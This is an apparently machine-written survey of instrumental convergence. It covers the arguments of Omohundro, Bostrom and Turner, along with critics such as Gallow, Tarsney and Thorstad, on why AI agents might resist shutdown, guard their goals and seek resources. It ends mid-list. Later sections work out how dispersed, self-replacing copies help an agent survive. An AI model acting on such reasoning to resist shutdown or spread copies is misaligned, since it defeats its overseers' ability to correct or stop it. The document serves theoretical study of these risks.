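# Survival and propagation as convergent goals, from single organisms to civilisations

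## The claim and the terms it needs

The claim that survival and propagation are convergent goals means that systems of very different kinds and sizes end up acting to survive and spread, whatever else they do and however differently they came about. The claim generalises from particular cases. Bacteria swim towards food and divide. Firms cut costs in a bad year and open branches in a good one. States guard their borders and have often pushed them outwards. Some writers expect the same of civilisations that learn to travel between stars, and of advanced AI systems, even when their assigned task has nothing to do with survival.

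So far this describes only behaviour, and the literature offers three explanations for it. Writers on AI mostly point to planning, arguing that survival helps with almost any goal, so an agent that thinks ahead will look after itself. Some biologists and systems theorists point to self-maintenance, arguing that a living thing is a process that has to keep renewing itself or stop. In evolutionary theory, the explanation is selection, since the things that last and spread are the ones left to observe. Accepting one of these explanations gives no particular reason to accept the others, and a system can fit just one of them.

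### Surviving, copying and spreading

This report uses three terms that are narrower than "survive" and "spread". Persistence is the continued existence of the same system over time. Replication is when a system makes new systems that resemble it. Propagation is any increase in a system's presence, whether by replication, growth or moving into new places. For example, a firm that doubles its workforce has propagated by growth without replicating.

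A system can have either persistence or replication without the other. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg illustrated replication without clear persistence in 1983, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Disappearing Act* (2013) reprints. His example is an amoeba named Alvin, who lives in a drop of pond water on Tuesday and divides at midnight into Amos and Ambrose. On Wednesday Alvin is nowhere in the drop, so his life must have ended, but Rosenberg finds it just as clear that Alvin did not die. Alvin replicated perfectly but failed to persist, or at least it is a puzzle whether he did, since neither offspring has a better claim than the other to be Alvin. So a system that copies itself has not thereby shown any tendency to preserve itself, and a system that guards itself carefully may never make a copy.

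Survival and propagation are still connected. Principia Cybernetica, an online encyclopedia of systems theory, starts from the premise that every arrangement of atoms eventually decays, and treats replication as a way to offset the decay. If a structure takes less time to copy itself than it lasts on average, the number of such structures grows exponentially for as long as resources hold out. The type then endures. A bacterial strain can far outlast any of its cells, so a statement that "it" survives is incomplete unless we know whether "it" means the cell or the strain.

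### Three mechanisms

Three cases are enough to illustrate all the mechanisms: a bacterium in a dish, a firm that makes shoes, and a chess program whose owner may switch it off.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) describes final goals as an agent's reason for being, around which it organises everything else it does. Suppose the chess program's only final goal is to win games. It can work out that it wins nothing while switched off, so staying on becomes an instrumental goal, although no programmer put it there. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro states this argument in a single sentence about chess. The shoe firm's directors can reason in the same way. They want profit, and a bankrupt firm earns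 none, so they keep a cash reserve. A convergent instrumental goal is one that serves a very wide range of final goals, as staying in operation seems to, though critics dispute how wide the range is. The bacterium's chemistry turns it towards sugar without any reasoning about goals or forecast of starvation.

A self-maintaining system repairs or rebuilds, through its own activity, the parts and conditions it depends on, which would otherwise decay. The bacterium's proteins break down and its membrane needs constant repair, so the cell takes in food and makes new parts from it. If it stops for too long, it falls apart. (Autopoiesis, literally "self-production", is one theory of such systems.) On this account, being alive consists of feeding and repair, and we need not look for a further goal that they serve. The shoe firm is in a roughly similar position. Its staff leave, its machines wear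 out and its customers drift away, so it has to hire, repair and sell just to stay the same size. The chess program does not maintain itself. Its disk will eventually fail, but the owner replaces the disk and pays for the electricity, so self-maintenance gives no reason to expect the program to resist being switched off.

Selection is a change in the makeup of a population that happens because some kinds last longer or are copied more than others. If two strains of bacteria share a dish with an antibiotic and only one can pump the drug out of its cells, that strain will probably make up most of the population a day later, though no cell planned this. Among shoe firms, a recession removes many of those without cash reserves, and new founders then imitate the survivors. Holding cash helps a firm just as much when its owner is superstitious about debt as when its directors have thought the decision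 through. Chess programs also form a population. Players keep and share the strong ones and delete the rest, so a program can end up on a million machines without representing its own future.

The usual measure of success under selection is fitness, the expected contribution of a type to later generations. Fitness combines survival and reproduction, so a type whose members die young can still be fitter if they reproduce fast enough. It is defined by expected contribution because actual contribution also depends on luck. A strain wiped out by a flood may still have been the fitter one.

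### What each mechanism needs

Planning needs an agent with goals, though both words can be taken in a fairly thin sense. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, calls any system intelligent if it tries to reach some goal by taking the actions most likely to reach it, whether it uses neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. The argument does not require feelings either. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, writes of an AI's fears and beliefs but allows the reader to take these as metaphor, because a system that can carry out complex courses of action to maximise an objective will behave as if it had such states.

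The agent needs some understanding of its own situation. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article from a reference site on AI alignment, points out that a program will not see more computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and that having more of it would help it achieve more. The article describes one exception. If programmers add computing power, results improve, and training reinforces whatever the system did beforehand, the system may come to seek computing power without understanding why it helps. This process is closer to selection than to planning, even though it happens inside a single machine.

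Self-maintenance requires no foresight, only a system that decays unless it works to maintain itself. Selection requires neither foresight nor upkeep. It needs many systems that differ in how long they last or how many copies they leave, and some tendency for copies to resemble the original. A single chess program on one computer meets only the condition for planning, and only if it is clever enough. The bacterium meets the conditions for self-maintenance and selection but not for planning. The shoe firm arguably meets all three, which makes firms hard to use as evidence for any one of them. A firm's cash reserve may reflect the directors' foresight or the ordinary upkeep of a going concern, or such reserves may be common only because firms without them have closed.

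The mechanisms also lead to different kinds of motive. Arbital illustrates this with air travel. Everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket because they needed one to get where they wanted to go, not because they have a special urge to buy tickets. A planner likewise has an interest in survival only while survival helps it reach its goal. If the chess program's goal counts wins by any program, and the owner means to replace it with a much stronger player, the same reasoning that led it to stay on now leads it to let the owner go ahead. Natural selection, by contrast, can build in the urge itself. Arbital's example is human curiosity, which people have as a drive in its own right and not merely as a calculation about which facts will be useful. Fear of death looks like another such drive.

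Authors do not always keep these explanations apart. Self-Aware Systems' *Minds Making Minds* (2011), a set of slides from Omohundro's company, presents resistance to shutdown and the search for resources as properties of any rational system, including humans, corporations, animals and political groups. The slides also attribute the survival and replication of organisms to evolution. Both explanations could be true of an animal that runs from a predator, but the first is about what a reasoner in its position would conclude, and the second is about which of its ancestors left offspring. In his talk, Omohundro suggests that the two are linked because competitors exploit irrational behaviour and natural selection then tends to remove it. Selection therefore pushes a population towards conduct a good planner would choose. He adds that evolution can act only on weaknesses that some competitor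 already exploits, whereas a self-improving AI could look for all its weaknesses in advance.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

The planning version has two founding texts. The earlier is Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which he posted online that November and published in 2008 in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence. He argues that an AI with a harmless goal will not necessarily be harmless, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His usual example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He says it would resist being unplugged, break into other computers and steal resources, and he compares it to a human sociopath with an obsession.

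The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), credits Omohundro with the pioneering work and restates the idea as a thesis about reasons. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might overcome. He notes that most adults file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom pairs two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals vary independently, so an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis makes a very intelligent machine's behaviour somewhat predictable, which the orthogonality thesis alone would seem to rule out. Bostrom calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, whichever of many possible goals the agent has and in many different circumstances.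 He infers that such values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Bostrom limits this claim to "many" agents, Omohundro qualifies his with "unless explicitly counteracted", and Arbital treats any claim of convergence as one about the default or the majority of cases.

The two lists overlap a good deal, although the authors divide the ground differently:

| What the agent seeks | Omohundro | Bostrom |
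|---|---|---|
| To stay in existence | Self-protection | Self-preservation |
| To keep its present goals | Protection of its utility function (the ranking of outcomes it acts on) and of the way it measures utility | Goal-content integrity |
| To think and decide better | Self-modelling, self-improvement, clearer goals, near-rational behaviour | Cognitive enhancement |
| To get more from what it has | Efficient use of resources | Technological perfection |
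| To have more | Acquisition of resources | Resource acquisition |

An earlier paper, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), lists the drives differently but also includes self-preservation. Its four drives are efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity.

Bostrom argues that an agent whose goal concerns the future will in many scenarios have a reason to preserve itself, because it can advance the goal later if it still exists. Humans also seem to value survival for its own sake, but Bostrom thinks an artificial agent need not.

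Neither list includes replication. Both authors discuss copies under other headings, but give them different roles. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, treats them chiefly as insurance against destruction. A system can replicate itself or create proxy agents that promote its goals, and it does best to scatter them so that no single accident reaches them all. Depending on how its goal is worded, several copies may also achieve more than one could. He thinks the original would still care about its own survival, because a system will usually be surer of its own commitment to its goals than of anyone else's.

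Bostrom discusses duplicates under goal-content integrity, because they weaken the case for self-preservation as people ordinarily understand it. A software agent that can switch bodies or make exact duplicates has little reason to protect one particular machine or running instance. It does have reason to protect its goal, so Bostrom regards goal-content integrity as in a sense more fundamental than survival. He also discusses copying in his remarks on technology and resources, where his example is von Neumann probes, spacecraft that repair and reproduce themselves. One successful launch could in time bring a large part of the observable universe within an agent's reach, if no one else lives there. The probes multiply because each new one gathers more resources for the agent, and they need not resemble it. In the terms set out above, the agent has propagated, perhaps without ever replicating.

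## Why an agent with almost any goal has reason to survive

A small decision problem can be used to check the planning argument. An agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among k other outcomes. We know nothing about its final goals, so we give each of the k + 1 outcomes a random utility, a number for how much the agent wants it. The utilities are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. The agent accepts shutdown only if that outcome has the highest utility. Each outcome is equally likely to rank highest, so the agent accepts shutdown with probability 1/(k + 1) and prefers survival with probability k/(k + 1). The probability that it prefers survival is 1/2 when k = 1, which is no tendency either way, and 9/10 when k = 9.

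Now suppose the agent can't choose among the nine outcomes of staying on, and a fair nine-sided die picks one instead. The agent then has to compare the utility of shutdown with the average utility of the nine. If utilities are drawn from a symmetric distribution (a draw is as likely to fall any given distance above the mean as below it), shutdown is the better option half the time. Staying on would keep the agent alive just as long as before and could lead to the same nine outcomes, but without a choice among them, the agent no longer tends to prefer survival. Survival therefore matters in this example because the agent has to survive to make the later choice.

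The even odds depend on the symmetry. An agent that values one of the ten outcomes at 1 and the rest at 0 prefers survival nine times in ten, even with the die. Survival gives it a one-in-nine chance of the outcome it values, and shutdown gives it no chance unless shutdown is that outcome. If the agent instead values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0, it prefers shutdown nine times in ten, because shutdown is probably one of the nine, while the die might land on the outcome worth 0.

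### What "most reward functions" means

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021) extends this kind of reasoning from a single choice to whole environments, which it models as Markov decision processes. Each process has a finite set of states, some actions, and fixed probabilities for which state follows when the agent takes a given action. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. Later rewards are shrunk by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, and an agent with γ close to 1 is patient.

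They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by the reward that agents with different reward functions could collect, on average, from a given state s:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the highest total discounted reward that an agent with reward function R can expect when starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control where it starts, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has power 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has power 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

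There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues take any one function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, which produces a family of functions. They say a claim holds for most reward functions if, in every such family, the claim is true of at least as many functions as its opposite is.

The proof works by pairing reward functions. Suppose that going left leads to one region, and going right leads to a region that contains a copy of the left one plus something extra. If a reward function makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the left region with those of its copy on the right makes right strictly better. Each function that favours left has its own partner, so at least as many reshufflings of the rewards favour right as favour left, and because of the extra options on the right, sometimes more do. In the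 decision with ten outcomes, a patient agent whose ten rewards all differ will favour survival in exactly nine tenths of the reshufflings. This is the same fraction as before, k/(k + 1), obtained without any probability distribution, although the count does treat every reshuffling as equal.

Turner and colleagues' result about survival concerns agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time, for which only where they end up matters. Such agents tend not to stay permanently in any given state when others are available. A robot can pass through a spot in the middle of a room and move on, but it can't leave a terminal state, which is how designers often represent shutdown. An agent that tends not to end up in a terminal state therefore tends not to enter it at all. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a moment in the video game Pac-Man when moving left means death. That move leads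 only to a "game over" state, while the other directions lead towards thousands of states where the agent could end up. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score.

How well this result applies to a real machine depends on its assumptions. The agent is patient, acts optimally, sees the whole state, and adds up rewards attached to states. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the next state, so the thousands of states beyond it give the agent no additional reason to survive. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions, which makes some reshufflings more likely than others. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the requirements of optimality and full observation. They find that many decision procedures, including some that are random and some that learn, are "retargetable", which roughly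 means that changing their settings can direct them towards different outcomes. They argue that such decision-makers also tend to seek power.

The option that leads to more power is not always the one more likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, describes a small environment in which going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going north-east to one with power 2/3, yet north is optimal with probability only 1/3, against 2/3 for north-east. Power is an average of how much agents could get, so a route can have high power because it is very good for a minority of agents, even if most would do better elsewhere. This caution applies more to power than to survival, because shutdown is normally an irreversible choice with one state on one side and many on the other. In such a choice, the larger side tends both to have more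 power and to be optimal.

### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) objects to a step that comes before any of this mathematics. He splits Bostrom's thesis into the claim that certain things would be useful to an agent if it had them and the claim that the agent would be rational to pursue them. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the money less than the time it would take and he would probably fail. Some people reply that a superintelligence could get such things with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes there are few drawbacks has already assumed something about the agent's desires.

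Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and choose among k = 9 outcomes, and the utility of each outcome, including shutdown, is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If staying on doesn't reduce utility, 90 per cent of such agents prefer it. If resisting shutdown reduces an agent's utility by 0.5, only about 40 per cent still prefer to stay on, even though survival is just as useful for reaching the other outcomes.

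Gallow then asks what an ideally rational agent, whom he calls Sia, would choose if her desires were random. He assumes that every possible world has the same expected value for her, that the distribution is symmetric around that expectation, and that we can't infer how much she likes one world from how much she likes another. Under these conditions, she is exactly as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse in any one-off decision, including a bare choice between living and dying. This generalises the even-odds result from the nine-sided die.

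With three or more acts, or with choices that come one after another, Gallow finds that her behaviour becomes slightly predictable. He identifies three biases:

- **Leaving less to chance.** The expected utility of a gamble averages over many worlds, so it tends to lie near the middle. The utility of a certain outcome varies more, which makes a certain outcome more often the best option (and more often the worst). In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the probabilities of being best are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.
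- **Keeping her present desires.** This holds in many simple decisions, though not in all.
- **Having more choices later.** Suppose Sia sees a new prize every day, and the game ends when she takes one. On the first day she compares one prize with the best of all the later ones, so she will probably wait.

The third bias follows the same logic as k/(k + 1). Still, Gallow gives no better than even odds to choices that promote survival, because the option that leads to more choices can also be the one that risks death. In his example, a game of Russian roulette, Sia can take a safe option, which certainly keeps her alive and ends the game, or she can play, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she lives, she faces the same two options again. Most of her possible plans begin by playing, because only one takes the safe option at once. Gallow concludes that, all else equal, random desires make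 her much more likely to risk her life than to protect it. The bias towards leaving less to chance can also count against survival, since keeping a novel and disruptive agent running may make the future less predictable than shutting it down would.

I don't think this refutes the ordinary case, and Gallow allows that the biases may overlap with self-preservation in particular decisions. In the roulette game, the safe option preserves Sia's life but removes her choices. Being switched off would normally end both, so Gallow's third bias then favours survival. He declines to say how common each kind of decision is, because he knows of no natural way to spread probabilities over all the decisions an agent might face. His even odds apply to survival as such, and a better prediction requires a description of the decision.

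### Tarsney's partial defence

Christian Tarsney thinks the sceptics have gone a little too far. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) models an agent moving through a finite decision tree, where some branchings are choices and others are chance events. At each point the agent has a set of lotteries available, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. Tarsney makes weaker assumptions about random goals than Gallow does. Swapping utilities between outcomes must leave the probabilities unchanged, no region of possible utility functions may have probability zero, and the agent must almost surely care about something.

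He separates three strengths of convergence. Suppose a proposed goal ranks one position in the tree above another. The goal is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. Each claim has to hold for every distribution that meets his conditions. He then compares four ways of giving one position more power than another:

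| The more powerful position offers | Convergence that Tarsney proves |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | Strict |
| A set of lotteries that extends the other's in every direction | Absolute |
| Every lottery the other offers, and more, once some outcomes trade places | Weak only |
| A set that extends the other's in every direction, once some outcomes trade places | Strict |

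The third row shows that agents are not always more likely to take the branch that leaves them more choices later. In one of Tarsney's trees, going up gives chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for three outcomes. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Agents go up if they prefer the first outcome to the second and down if they prefer the second, so the two moves are equally likely. The extra lottery doesn't change this because it appeals only to agents that would have gone down anyway.

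Survival ranks near the top of the table. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever happens without it. A surviving agent could get much the same lottery by doing nothing, and it can usually do other things too. Tarsney concludes that survival always gives more power in the first sense and typically in the second. The second result is stronger than k/(k + 1), because it covers nearly every agent that cares about anything. If the world could turn out better or worse without the agent, and the agent can make the better outcomes even slightly more likely, it gains by surviving. It will also accept a small enough risk of something bad in order to stay alive.

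Tarsney calls treating death as equivalent to doing nothing "a modicum of idealization", and his disagreement with Gallow is largely about this idealisation. Gallow insists that real decisions are what he calls grand-world decisions, in which different acts always have different outcomes, even if the only difference is which act the agent chose. An agent might care whether it is dead or merely idle, and if it can care about that, the lottery it gets from death is never exactly among those it could have while alive, so the first two rows no longer apply. Tarsney's idealisation looks harmless to me for an agent that cares only about things outside itself, such as the number of paperclips in the world, but it leaves out part of the question for an agent with preferences about its own existence or conduct.

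Tarsney also proves that no ranking of every possible position by power could be a convergent goal. In a version of the proof with ten outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that is easy to please, with nine outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, has an expected value of 1 in the first position and 11/12 in the second. For an agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and nine worth 0, the values are 1/9 and 1/4. Which position a random agent is more likely to prefer depends on which sort of agent is more common, and we can't determine that if we know nothing about its goals.

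This result limits predictions about power far more than predictions about survival. Tarsney's measures can usually rank being alive with options against being dead. Ranking is harder when an agent has to choose between two ways of living, such as having more money or more allies.

Prediction becomes easier again when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Every expected-utility maximiser would do at least about as well from that position as from any other, so the difficulty of comparing lesser positions hardly matters. Most would be tempted to seek it unless the attempt would badly set back their goals or their prospects were already very good. In a world of many rivals, where no agent can hope for such a position, Tarsney thinks convergence may help us predict relatively little. One agent's power also doesn't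 always reduce another's. If a group of friends all want mushrooms on their pizza, and each would defer to anyone who asked for something else, each of them has absolute power over the toppings.

### What counts as promoting a goal

On the standard view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means to promote a goal. If it means raising the probability of success, we need a baseline to compare against, and that baseline cannot be the probability of success if the agent does nothing. Suppose Artie will get a job if he leaves the hiring committee alone and will lose it if he does anything at all. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, but it cannot raise his chances above what they are when he does nothing.

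Sharadin's preferred repair is to make promotion a comparison, so that an act promotes a goal *rather than* some particular alternative. He applies this to acquiring extreme amounts of resources. Almost any goal plausibly gains from extreme resources rather than none, but this makes an agent dangerous only if those are its two options. The general claim fails for the alarming comparison, which is between extreme and moderate resources. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

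Sharadin's argument is about resources, and it is weaker when applied to survival, because a person with a hand on an off switch presents the agent with something close to two options. It still applies to how long the agent needs to survive. A robot sent to buy gum has a reason to exist until it has bought the gum, but that goal gives it no reason to exist the next day. The case for indefinite survival depends on the agent having a goal it can go on serving indefinitely, such as calculating more digits of pi, and Sharadin points out that nobody has shown that most possible goals are of that kind.

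He also considers an account on which an act promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the agent wants. If Sia's goal is to count all the sand on a beach, a world in which she has counted 99 per cent of it fits her goal better than one in which she has counted half. Her existence alone doesn't improve the fit, so on this account survival would not in itself promote her goal. I think this is a weaker objection than it looks, because defenders of the account usually add that an act also promotes a goal by raising the chance of success, and survival does that.

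Sharadin distinguishes having something from pursuing it, much as Gallow does, even for agents with open-ended goals. Extreme resources may be useful to such an agent but not worth the difficulty and danger of acquiring them. The convergence argument is stronger for survival, because a running agent already has it and doesn't need to acquire anything unless someone threatens it. If someone does, the agent has to weigh the difficulty and danger of resisting.

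### From useful to catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims to show how much further the argument has to go before it supports fears of disaster. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is that these agents would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power over its future.

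An argument for the first claim does not by itself establish the second, because agents usually have several goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The third claim requires an agent willing to accept the ruin of humanity in pursuit of its goals. An agent that is slightly misaligned, meaning that it has some goals its makers did not want, need not be willing to do this. For example, an AI that placed a little too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but no threat to anybody.

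Thorstad's three criticisms of Turner and colleagues bear on survival to different degrees. One is that a theorem about avoiding shutdown cannot show that an agent will try to disempower anyone. At most, he argues, it suggests that an agent already determined to do so would be hard to stop. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents will accumulate resources at others' expense. This objection leaves the survival result intact but blocks the inference from it to catastrophe.

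Thorstad's second criticism does apply to survival. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move among but never leave, filled with harmless activities such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either we can make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent will treat all those states as much the same, in which case counting states is not a good guide to what it will do.

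The small decision has the same weakness. If we split shutdown into 91 versions, each with its own random utility and all open to the agent's choice, the probability of preferring survival falls from 9/10 to 9/100. The number k therefore has to count differences the agent might care about, which a designer's list of states may not include. A defender can reply that a working agent in the real world affects far more things that anyone might care about than an idle one does. That seems right to me, but it is a claim about the world and about plausible goals that does not follow from the theorem.

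Thorstad's remaining criticism is that an agent acts on its actual goals, not reshuffled versions of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. The reversed values are just as easy to write down, but that doesn't mean he could easily have held them. Adding blackmail and murder as options increases the number of reshufflings that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. Similarly, if an AI system's training reliably produces goals that favour accepting shutdown, it does not matter how many other goals would favour resistance. This objection applies to both survival and power. The theorems remain true, but they are useful only when we really are ignorant of the agent's goals.

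### When the agent would rather stop

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that survival helps with a wide range of single goals. He argues that an agent with several goals may still choose to stop if one of them is respect for what people want. A global catastrophe would also make many goals much harder to achieve, so an agent whose continued operation would cause one may have more reason than usual to allow shutdown. Evidence about ordinary situations therefore does not automatically apply to the situations people fear most.

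The same paper examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent with a shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, act to make a press less likely, or act to make it more likely. Thornley assumes, among other conditions, that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it plans by reasoning backwards from its later choices, and that it does not care about tampering with the button for its own sake. He proves that such an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen afterwards. The theorem does not establish which outcome the agent prefers, so to predict resistance we need a further reason to think it prefers to carry on. The small decision gives such a reason only when carrying on leaves the agent more to choose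 from.

Of these assumptions, designers might most hope to break the one about tampering, since an agent could care about how it treats the button as well as about what happens afterwards. Thorstad also suggests that preferences can depend on requests. His dog would rather eat what it has picked up on a walk, but drops it when asked. An AI system might similarly prefer to keep working unless someone asks it to stop.

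All these arguments treat survival as a means, but *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how it might also become an end. Suppose a person's final goal is for an agent to shut down. Each step towards shutdown is useful, so an agent that confuses what is useful with what is rewarding will treat each step as a reward. It may then have an incentive never to take the last step, because it can collect rewards only while it is running.

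## When making copies or successors serves a goal

A running agent already exists, but making copies of itself takes time and materials it could use for something else. The ability to make copies is useful for a very wide range of goals because it adds options without removing any. Whether the agent should use that ability depends on its goal, the dangers it faces and the resources copying requires.

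### The agent and its goal

An agent survives if the same system keeps running, and its goal survives if some system keeps pursuing it. Either can happen without the other. Tarsney describes a powerful agent whose goal changes from maximising the number of paperclips to minimising it. The agent has survived, but it now works against its old goal, which is worse for that goal than if someone had destroyed the agent.

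In the opposite case, an agent ends while its goal carries on, like the chess program that lets its owner replace it with a stronger player. Bostrom suggests that continuity of goals becomes a key part of what survival means for software agents that freely swap bodies, memories and skills. In an extreme example from LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, two AIs have the same goal, and the less capable one may destroy itself so that the stronger one can take control.

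Suppose an agent has only one computer and must either keep running on it or hand it over to a successor. The agent would achieve its goal with probability 0.5. The successor would achieve it with probability 0.8 if it shares the goal, and would contribute nothing if it does not. Handing over is better only if the agent is more than 62.5 per cent sure that the successor shares its goal, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. The threshold is higher if a successor with the wrong goal would do harm. With a second computer, the agent could start the successor and keep running too, so it would have a reason to accept its own end only if the two conflicted in some other way.

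An agent may also change its goal because doing so serves the goal it has now. Omohundro expects a defeated military system to prefer an altered goal that keeps some of the original over complete destruction. In Bostrom's less desperate cases, an agent might adopt keeping promises as a final goal so that others will trust it, or delete a part of its utility function that takes more resources to store than it is ever likely to be worth.

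### Whether an agent has to keep its goal

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for reasons). The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. They argue that abandoning a goal is not itself a failure to take a required means to any goal the agent has.

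Suppose an agent wants to make paperclips and can make ten a day. On Monday it makes all ten, and that evening it deletes the goal. On Tuesday it makes none, but it no longer wants to, so it never has the goal while failing to achieve it.

Critics reply that the agent makes its mistake on Monday evening, when it decides to delete the goal. It still wants Tuesday's clips at that point, and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting them. Southan and colleagues answer that a goal is unlike other means. An agent that throws away its wire will fail on Tuesday at something it still wants, whereas an agent that deletes the goal will no longer want the clips by then. The critics think an agent is irrational when it passes up a means it needs, even if it no longer has the goal when the failure arrives.

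Much of this disagreement is about what it means to have a goal. An agent that judges both days by Monday's goal will keep that goal, because keeping it yields 20 clips and deleting it yields 10. An agent that considers only Monday expects 10 clips either way, so it has no reason to prefer one option. An agent that judges each day by the goal it will have that day may even do best to switch to a trivially easy goal. The timing problem is a real difficulty for anyone who expects the last two kinds of agent to preserve their goals. It matters much less for an agent that cares now about the total number of clips, which is the kind of agent the argument for survival also assumes.

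The same reasoning seems to count against having an instrumental reason to survive. An agent that lets someone destroy it on Monday evening has no goals on Tuesday either, so it too never fails at a goal it has. Anyone who thinks the paperclip maker has an instrumental reason to avoid destruction should think it has about as good a reason to keep its goal. Southan and colleagues' conclusion is about what rationality requires, so most agents could still keep their goals in practice. Gallow's agents with random desires lean towards keeping theirs in many simple decisions.

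### Copies as insurance

Suppose a goal requires at least one working copy of the agent, and each copy fails with probability 0.1 in any year. If the failures are independent, three copies all fail in the same year with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Copies extend survival much more when the survivors replace those that fail. Three copies without replacement last about 18 years on average, compared with 10 years for one. If the survivors restore the number to three at the end of every year, the average time until all three fail in the same year is 1,000 years. Most of the gain comes from repeatedly replacing failed copies, and only a little from starting with two extra.

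If the three copies also share a cause of failure, such as a fire in the building that houses them, with probability 0.02 a year, the chance of losing everything becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.021. Ten copies in the same building would only reduce this to about 0.020, because the fire destroys any number of them. If the agent puts its three copies in three buildings, each with an independent 0.02 risk of fire, the chance of losing all three falls to about 0.0016. So the agent gains much more by dispersing its copies than by adding more in one place.

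Exact copies have the same flaws, so an attacker who finds a way into one can probably get into all of them, however far apart they are. The agent could make its copies differ, but it would then have more trouble ensuring that they all still shared its goal.

The calculation changes if each copy has to produce its own successors. Suppose that each copy leaves two copies with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves none. The average is 1.2, so the expected population grows by 20 per cent per generation. Let q be the probability that the line from one founder eventually dies out. Either the founder leaves no copies, or it leaves two and both of their lines die out, so

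q = 0.4 + 0.6q²

The solutions are 2/3 and 1, and the extinction probability in this kind of branching process is the smaller one. Two lines in three therefore die out, even though the population grows on average. Of the lines that die out, 60 per cent do so because the founder leaves no copies. With ten independent founders, the chance that every line dies out is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.017.

An agent that relies on successors therefore has a reason to start with several. But if the copies are so unreliable that each has a probability of 0.5 or less of leaving two copies, every line eventually dies out, however many founders there are.

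### What a machine needs in order to copy itself

These examples assume that an agent can copy itself. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out what this requires in lectures in the late 1940s, which Arthur Burks edited and published in 1966 as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. The difficulty is that a machine seems to need to be more complicated than anything it builds, because it must contain both a plan of the product and the tools to build it. A machine's complete plan of itself would also seem to need to include a plan of the plan, and so on without end.

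Von Neumann's solution has four parts:

- **A constructor**, A, which can build any machine from a supply of parts if it has a description of that machine.
- **A copier**, B, which duplicates any description without interpreting it.
- **A control unit**, C, which runs the constructor, then the copier, and then attaches the new description to the new machine.
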